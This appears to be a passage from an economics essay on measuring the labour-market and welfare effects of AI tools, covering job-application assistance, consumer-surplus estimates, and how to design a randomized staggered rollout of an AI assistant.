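Help for job applicants may benefit them at other people's expense. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online labour platform in 2021. A random half got software that corrected errors and suggested clearer wording in their profiles, without using generative AI. They were 8% more likely to be hired than the other half (95% interval 3% to 13%), and employers were just as satisfied with them. This suggests that clearer writing helped employers choose, and didn't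 mislead them into hiring weaker candidates.

If the number of jobs was fixed, though, every additional hire displaced another applicant. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they can't measure this displacement, but expect it to be small because the newcomers were also competing with established workers. Their argument supports a small loss per competitor but not a small total loss, because spreading the displaced hires over more people doesn't reduce the number of hires displaced.

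Evidence on the whole market comes from Freelancer.com, which launched a tool in April 2023 that writes a cover letter tailored to the job. Only members on certain plans had access. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared members with and without access and found that access raised the chance of an employer getting in touch by 5.2%, though this result isn't robust. They found no change in total hiring or wages. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a response from the employer fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' past ratings, which favours established workers over newcomers. The finding of no change in total hiring or wages comes from a before-and-after comparison on one platform, where the tool launched a month after GPT-4 came out, so the study could have missed a modest change.

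In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used earlier data from the same platform to simulate a market where letters carry no information about ability. The most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total surplus by 4%. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because they save slightly more on wages than they lose from weaker hires, and the combined surplus falls by 1%. The simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from AI. It also removes written signals completely, whereas Freelancer.com's tool wrote only 17% of letters. This difference may be why Cui and colleagues didn't see wages fall.

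### What are the outcomes worth?

Weighing an employer's saved hour against a jobseeker's wasted one requires a common unit, and economists normally use money. Prices are a poor guide to AI's value to its users, many of whom pay nothing. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) valued free digital services by offering people money to give them up. Some participants could actually be paid to lose access to Facebook, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

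Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used a hypothetical version of the method for AI. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average value per user, $124.50 a month. The annual consumer surplus is then

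$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 ≈ $172 billion

The same calculation gave $116 billion for July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The total rose because the number of users grew, even though the value per user fell slightly. The estimates already account for subscription fees, since people who give up a tool also stop paying for it.

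The total depends heavily on a minority of users. The median user would give up AI for a month for $11.48, while about 12% refused even $500. Counting those people at $500 each adds 0.12 × 500 = $60 to the average, which is almost half of the average. If the offers were evenly spread, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and some 33 turned it down. The fitted curve also uses answers to the lower offers. The true value could be higher, because some of those 33 might have refused $1,000 too. But the offers were hypothetical, so people gave up no money by refusing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level.

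The loss from a year without AI also can't be estimated by multiplying the loss from a month by twelve. It might be more than twelve times as large for people who can postpone their AI work for a month, and less for people who would find substitutes or get used to working without it. The survey also asked about losing every AI tool at once, so the figure can't be used to value a single assistant, since someone who loses only one can switch to another. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, so adding the surplus to productivity gains measured at their employers would count some benefits twice.

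For workers, the main outcomes are pay, hours and job quality. Lower turnover can be a sign that a job has become more bearable, and Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, note that departures of newer customer-support agents fell sharply in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study. A more direct measure is what people would pay to keep doing the work. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which participants design computer games with an AI coding agent and state how much they would pay to keep the job. That amount reflects both expected earnings and enjoyment.

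A saved hour is worth the hourly wage only if the worker uses it for equally valuable work or would give up an hour's pay for an hour off. An evaluator who counts both the saved hour and the extra output produced in it counts the same benefit twice.

The total should be net of the tool's costs, including training and the time spent checking its output. Suppose the 100 sellers earn $10 on each sale and the tool costs $15 a week. When half the sellers use it, each user earns an extra $20 and is $5 better off after the fee. Once all 100 use it, each is back at 10 sales and $15 worse off than before the tool existed. If the supplier spends $5 a week per seller on computing and staff, the other $10 is profit, which is a transfer from the sellers to the supplier. The sellers together lose $1,500 a week, but society loses only $500, or less if buyers benefited from the better descriptions.

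### Who gains when jobs, pay and prices adjust?

A trial usually holds pay and prices fixed, but they can change once everyone has the tool. Fruits and Stout describe a trial by Ali Merali with 300 translators, in which a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the AI model cut the time per task by 12.3% and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. If pay per task is fixed, the time saved alone raises earnings per minute by 14%. Outside a trial, clients who know the work has become quicker may offer less for it.

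Suppose each translator goes from 10 documents a day to 12. If customers still want 600 documents a day, agencies now need 50 translators instead of 60. If competition brings prices down and demand grows to 720 documents, all 60 keep their jobs and customers gain. If the agencies cut the rate per document by a sixth, translators earn what they did before and the gain goes to the agencies or their customers. The measured effect on output per translator is 20% in all three cases.

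Sellers can also raise prices in response to an AI deployment, which reduces users' gains. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) describes a simulated car-rental market, run with language models, in which AI assistants helped renters avoid extra fees. The rental companies responded by raising the daily rate and recovered about half of their lost fee revenue. Renters with assistants kept about two-thirds of their initial savings, and renters without them saw no clear change. Real companies may behave differently, but a trial of this market that ended on the first day would have overstated the lasting benefit.

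Estimates from real labour markets depend on which workers are compared. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers about ChatGPT use to Danish administrative records for 11 occupations exposed to AI. Fruits and Stout report that the study found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. If users and non-users would otherwise have followed parallel trends, comparing them can show whether users gained relative to non-users, but not whether both groups changed equally, for example because AI made the work easier and lowered pay for everyone in the occupation. A survey of people working in an occupation also leaves out applicants whom employers never hired.

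Comparing occupations can capture some of those losses. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 16% relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while employment of senior workers held steady. Bouke Klein Teeselink, studying British firms, also found cuts concentrated in junior roles, along with lower advertised salaries. But these estimates also include the effects of anything else that hit the exposed occupations at the same time. Raymond and Dillon, for example, found that Copilot explains at most about half of the fall in technical hiring.

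Comparing firms can introduce a different bias, because firms that adopt AI may already have been planning other changes. Rice and Guerrini's *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026) used earnings calls to identify listed companies that had adopted AI, and matched 1,296 of them to similar companies that hadn't. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters. But a company that was planning to restructure anyway might also talk more about AI, and matching on past results can't remove that bias.

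Even an unbiased comparison of firms would not give the effect on total employment. If comparison firms hire the people that adopters no longer hire, the employment gap between the two groups counts each of those workers twice, like the sales in the first example. So the fall in junior hiring at firms using Copilot need not mean fewer junior jobs overall. Raymond and Dillon point out that these workers may have found jobs at smaller employers or in other technical occupations. The total effect could also be worse than the firm-level effect if adopters expanded by taking business from competitors that then cut jobs.

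### Does willingness to pay measure welfare?

Valuing AI by what people would pay for it, or accept to give it up, assumes that their choices reveal what makes them better off. That assumption can fail when people compete. If all 100 sellers have the tool and one gives it up, that seller drops from 10 sales a week to about 6.7. The seller loses $33 in profit but saves the $15 fee, and so would need about $18 a week to stop using the tool. Multiplying by 100 gives a surplus of $1,800 a week, although the tool has left the sellers $1,500 a week worse off. The calculation is wrong because the $18 measures what one seller loses by giving up the tool while the others keep it.

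Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The standard measure showed a positive effect on welfare, but the effect turned negative once the researchers accounted for the harm of being left out while others use the platforms. The $172 billion estimate for AI does not include this kind of correction.

Some demand for AI comes from fear of falling behind. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60, knowing that their answer could decide whether they got the subscription or money. They would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. In follow-up experiments, higher use by others didn't make parents think the AI was better, which points to social pressure as the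 reason.

Some parents also read about a trial in which students with unrestricted AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. Their beliefs about AI's effect on skills became much more negative, but they were willing to pay just as much. In this group, 57% would prefer that no students used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. So parents can be willing to pay for a product even when they would prefer that no students used it. These preferences don't prove that AI harms students, since parents can be wrong and this group had read about only one trial.

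Habit causes a similar problem even when people aren't competing. Workers who have fallen out of practice lose more by giving up an AI assistant than they gained by getting it, so the payment they would want for giving it up overstates how much it has improved their lives.

Incomes matter too, because a rich person can offer more for a small convenience than a poor person can for something important. One remedy is to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. If a dollar's weight is inversely proportional to income, $10 for someone earning $20,000 counts as much as $50 for someone earning $100,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and the value users put on AI, so weighting might not change their estimate much. Weighting would matter more for a tool that saves well-paid managers time but takes work away from freelancers.

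Economists still use willingness to pay because it lets people judge their own lives and covers benefits that companies don't record, such as help with a letter to a landlord. Researchers can also account for competition by asking people in a survey to value the tool twice, once if they alone lose it and once if everyone does. Each of the sellers would want $18 a week to be the only one to give up the tool, but would pay up to $15 a week for all of them to give it up.

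## Which design would separate real benefits from the rival explanations?

An employer can answer most objections to AI evaluations in a single study, but it has to plan the study before any staff get the AI assistant. Once staff have used the assistant for months, some will refuse to give it up, and there may be no group left that has never used one.

Suppose a company has 480 customer-service teams of 20 people, with six months of records on each, and wants to know whether an AI assistant would help them solve more customers' problems. A lottery puts 160 teams into each of three groups:

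- The AI group gets the assistant in four waves of 40 teams, starting in January, March, May and July.
- The comparison group gets a better search function for standard replies, without AI, on the same four dates.
- The hold-out group keeps the existing software until the end of the year.

The lottery draws whole teams because teammates share tips and pass cases to one another. It runs separately within each site so that no group gets most of its teams from the busiest site. Every team gets the same hours of training and the same number of visits from the researchers, but the hold-out teams are trained on an unrelated subject, such as data protection. Managers introduce both tools in the same words. The company logs every use of the assistant, and of public chatbots on work computers. At the end, interviewers phone a random sample of customers and ask whether the company solved their problem.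 The interviewers don't know which group each customer's team was in.

| Feature | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| A lottery decides who gets the assistant, and when | Better or keener teams adopted first |
| Whole teams get the same tool | Teammates without the assistant benefited from it too |
| Equal training and contact in every group | Staff worked harder because researchers were watching |
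| A new tool without AI | Staff responded to having something new, or expected it to help |
| A hold-out group for the whole year | Results would have improved anyway, or the gain was brief |
| Logged use | The tool seemed useless because few people used it, or because the other groups used AI as well |
| Blind interviews with customers | The assistant changed the records and not the service |

The gap between the AI and hold-out groups estimates the total gain from deploying the assistant. The gap between the AI and comparison groups estimates how much better the assistant is than an ordinary new tool. If the teams compete for the same customers, the company should also randomly vary the share of teams that get the assistant at each site.

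Companies often don't keep a hold-out group. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that handled chats under human supervision. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the trial covered 647 workers and lasted 17 days, and every worker got the system the day after it ended.

### What a random order changes

When start dates are random, the analyst doesn't have to assume parallel trends. Athey and Imbens (2018) prove in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that if teams also don't affect one another, comparing teams with different start dates in any month gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of starting earlier.

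Random start dates also make negative weights less of a concern. *Negative Weights are No Concern in Design-Based Specifications* (Borusyak and Hull, 2023) distinguishes between the weights under one particular draw of dates and the expected weights across all possible draws. In the earlier two-team rollout, suppose one team always gains 10% from the assistant and the other always gains 2%. In period 3, two-way fixed effects (TWFE) gives a weight of minus one half to the team that started first and plus one half to the other. Because each team is equally likely to start first, each has an expected weight of zero in period 3. In period 2, each has an expected weight of one half. No expected weight is negative, and the estimate is 6%, the average of the two gains, whichever team starts first.

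A random order doesn't help if gains grow with experience, as the original two-team example showed. Borusyak and Hull also warn that their result may not apply to regressions with an intercept for every unit, such as TWFE. The analyst can avoid the problem by using group-time averages, with the hold-out group as the control.

If the company also wants a TWFE estimate, a large enough hold-out group prevents negative weights. Borusyak and colleagues prove that there are none if the hold-out teams have at least as many team-months of data before the first launch as the later waves spend waiting after it. The later waves, of 40 teams each, wait two, four and six months, or 40 × (2 + 4 + 6) = 480 team-months. The 160 hold-out teams provide that many in three months, and the company has six months of records. However, *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) concludes that the presence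 or absence of negative weights doesn't settle whether the margins of error are adequate.

Random dates allow more precise estimates than difference-in-differences (DiD) too. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, consider estimates of the form

difference after launch − b × difference before launch

Difference-in-differences (DiD) subtracts all of the pre-launch difference between the groups (b = 1), while comparing the groups only after launch subtracts none of it (b = 0). If a lottery assigns the groups, that difference is zero on average, so any fixed value of b gives an unbiased estimate. The most precise value depends on how well past outcomes predict later ones. If outcomes vary equally in both periods and have a correlation of 0.3, DiD has 1.4 times the variance of the simple comparison after launch, while setting b to 0.3 gives 9% less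 variance than the simple comparison.

Roth and Sant'Anna applied the staggered version of this method to a training programme that Chicago police officers took in random order. Across the outcomes they studied, the standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with group-time averages. The new analysis could rule out falls in complaints of more than 13%, compared with 33% for the earlier one.

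They also propose a test that reshuffles the lottery's start dates thousands of times and counts how often chance alone produces a result at least as extreme as the real one. If the assistant affects nobody, the test has the correct false-positive rate even with few teams.

### Stepped-wedge trials in medicine

Medical researchers call a randomized rollout a stepped-wedge trial if every clinic starts without the treatment and has it by the end. The design suits hospitals that can't train everyone at once. It can also be more ethical than leaving some clinics out when people expect the treatment to do more good than harm, according to Nickless, Voysey and Yu (2015) in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge*. But the treated data mostly come later than the untreated data, so if service is improving everywhere, a useless treatment will appear to work unless the analysis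 accounts for the date.

UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, used this design to test an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, explain that UW Health couldn't give the scribe to everyone at once but wanted to guarantee that everyone would get it. It randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves in a 24-week trial that began in October 2024.

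According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, the scribe lowered a burnout score by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and cut documentation time by 0.36 hours a day. The trial had no comparison tool, and clinicians knew when they had the scribe, so expectation may explain part of the change in burnout. The time saving is more convincing because it comes from computer logs. Work outside normal hours also appeared to fall, but in Afshar and Baumann (2026), *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, the fall was no longer statistically significant once the most extreme 3% of observations were left out. Only clinicians willing to use the scribe could join, so the results may not apply to reluctant ones.

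Participants completed 99.7% of the trial's surveys. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that in earlier pilots of AI scribes without random assignment, only 22% of users at Mass General Brigham answered the survey after 84 days, and 11% at Emory after 60. With so few replies, much of the reported benefit could reflect enthusiasts being more likely to respond.

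Analysts of stepped-wedge trials traditionally assumed that a treatment works immediately and that its effect stays constant. If the effect instead grows with use, the estimate can have the wrong sign, as with TWFE. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* that allowing for such growth commonly requires 1.5 to 3 times as many participants, and often far more. Long-term effects are especially hard to estimate because few clinics remain untreated by the time others have used the treatment for long.

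Kenny and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers studying lasting effects consider keeping an untreated group throughout. They find that extra data from before the rollout add substantial statistical power, while extra periods at the end add little. The company's hold-out group serves as the untreated group, and its six months of earlier records supply the pre-rollout data.

### How large does the study have to be?

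The size depends on the smallest effect the company wants to detect. Suppose that is 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.3 cases a day if the standard deviation between agents is 3 cases. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 workers

The constant 7.84 is the one from the Kenyan clinical trial. This formula assumes that the lottery draws individual workers. But people on the same team share a manager and often the same kind of customer, so 20 teammates provide less information than 20 unrelated workers. The required number rises by a factor of

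1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation

The within-team correlation is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. Kenny and colleagues use 0.05, roughly the median in an earlier survey of trials. For teams of 20, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

| What the lottery draws | Workers per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual workers | 1,570 | – |
| Teams of 20 | 3,060 | 153 |
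| Teams of 20, if only 30% of workers use the tool | 34,000 | 1,700 |

The 160 teams per group in the example are therefore just enough if nearly everyone uses the assistant. If only 30% do and it has no effect on the others, an effect of 0.1 among users becomes 0.03 across the group. The required number of teams is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises about elevenfold (1 / 0.3²).

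Problems that keep people from using the tool are much easier to fix before the lottery. UW Health first spent more than three months testing its scribe with 20 clinicians. Changes to the clinical note template had reduced the accuracy of diagnostic codes from 79% to 35%, and a new template and more training restored it. In the trial, the median clinician used the scribe for 71% of notes, weighted by the number of notes.

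Making teams larger doesn't greatly reduce the number needed. With 40 people per team, each group still needs 116 teams, and even with enormous teams it would need about 78. Using earlier records helps more. If teams' past and later averages have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the past average removes 36% of the variance in the later averages, and each group needs only 98 teams of 20 people.

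Some employers are big enough for the full design. Ni and colleagues report that the 5,940 agents in Alibaba's first trial were 15.6% of Taobao's official agents, which implies a total of about 38,000. A company with only 60 teams could drop the comparison tool and split its teams evenly between the assistant and the hold-out group. It could then detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, or 0.18 with the same adjustment for past results, but could easily miss a smaller gain.

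### When the assistant changes during the study

The supplier will probably replace the model behind the assistant within a year. Afshar and Baumann warn that the supplier of UW Health's scribe could update it without notice, so it might not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Their team tested every two weeks for sudden changes in use, time spent on notes and work outside normal hours. This kind of monitoring can detect that something changed, but it can't measure the value of a new version.

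Starting teams on different dates helps because it separates how long a team has used the tool (exposure time) from the date (calendar time). Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) show in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* that if effects vary with one of these, a model that lets them vary only with the other can give an estimate with the wrong sign.

Suppose the supplier upgrades the assistant at the start of May. In their third and fourth months of use (March and April), the teams that started in January solve 4 more cases a week than the hold-out teams. At the same stage (May and June), the teams that started in March solve 7 more. Both waves have equal experience at that stage, so the upgrade seems to add 3 cases a week. But the assistant might also have become more useful in May for another reason, such as customers asking simpler questions.

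A second lottery would rule that out by keeping a random half of the AI teams on the old version for two months after the upgrade. If all 160 teams had the assistant by then, the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between versions. The supplier has to agree to keep the old version running, so the company should put this in the contract. Researchers can compare competing products in the same way. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither.

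The logs should record the model version, instructions and settings behind every suggestion, so that researchers can report which versions their estimate covers. A company deciding whether to renew a subscription needs an estimate of the service's effect with its upgrades included, while someone choosing between two models needs a separate estimate for each.

### Registration, data access and the cost of waiting

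Before the lottery, the company should publicly register its main outcome, the comparison that will test it and the date of the analysis. Otherwise, with four waves, twelve months and several outcomes to choose from, an analyst could try combinations until one looked impressive. UW Health's trial had two main outcomes and divided the 5% significance level equally between them in advance. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points with a p-value of 0.04, which missed the 0.025 threshold but would have been significant if it had been the only main outcome.

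Outside researchers should get the data directly from the systems that record them and be free to publish whatever they find. UW Health's supplier didn't fund the trial, and Afshar and colleagues released the protocol and analysis code. Direct access also lets researchers check whether the company followed the random assignment. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error temporarily gave some control clinicians the AI tool, and Agweyu and colleagues recorded 45 protocol violations as a result.

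Staff should be able to keep their data out of the research, and managers shouldn't use the logs to rate them. At UW Health, an ethics board reviewed the trial, clinicians consented to the research and patients consented to being recorded. The plan should specify how much harm would end the study early.

Delaying access to the assistant costs money if it works. Suppose a licence costs $20 a month and the assistant is worth $60 a month per worker. Withholding it from the 3,200 hold-out workers for a year then forgoes a net benefit of 3,200 × $40 × 12, or about $1.5 million. But if the assistant proves worthless, the company avoids spending about $2.3 million a year on licences for all 9,600 workers.

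### If the employer can't randomize access

Without a lottery for access, the company can still log use, give every team equal attention and keep interviewers blind. But it can no longer be sure that the groups are alike, and the fallback designs differ in how well they make up for that.

The strongest design uses a lottery to assign invitations to training on the assistant, rather than access to it. The invitation then serves as an instrument for using the assistant, provided that the training doesn't improve people's work except through that use. If most people would use the assistant without an invitation, the invitation has little effect on use and the study needs a very large sample.

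If the company can't hold a lottery, the best fallback is a rollout whose dates are unrelated to performance, such as one that follows a procurement cycle. Comparing only teams that eventually get the assistant can make it more plausible that the dates are unrelated. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of American social security offices in which some characteristics predicted whether an office would close, but none consistently predicted when. The company should check whether a team's past results predict its start date. Even if they don't, the estimate will include the effect of anything else that arrived on the same schedule, such as new managers.

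If managers choose when each team gets the assistant, the company has to rely on difference-in-differences (DiD), using one of the newer estimators and calculating how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the result. A second analysis that adjusts for past results can give a range. Suppose the teams with the assistant go from 12 cases a day to 14 while the others go from 10 to 11, so the gap between them grows from 2 cases to 3. DiD assumes the gap would have stayed at 2 without the assistant, which gives an estimated effect of 3 − 2 = 1 case a day. If gaps between teams normally shrink by half from one period to the next, the gap would have fallen to 1, and the estimate is 3 − 1 = 2.

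Arkhangelsky and Imbens explain why the true effect may lie between these figures. When the adopters start ahead, DiD underestimates the effect if managers chose teams only by their past results, and adjusting for past results overestimates it if parallel trends holds. Both figures can be wrong if managers chose teams they expected to have a good year.

Comparing cases where people chose to use AI with cases where they didn't is much weaker. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that doctors in one emergency department spent 28% less time on documentation during their shifts when they used an AI scribe. They used it for only 11.2% of patients, mostly less urgent cases that didn't need an interpreter. Notes on those patients might have taken less time even without the scribe.
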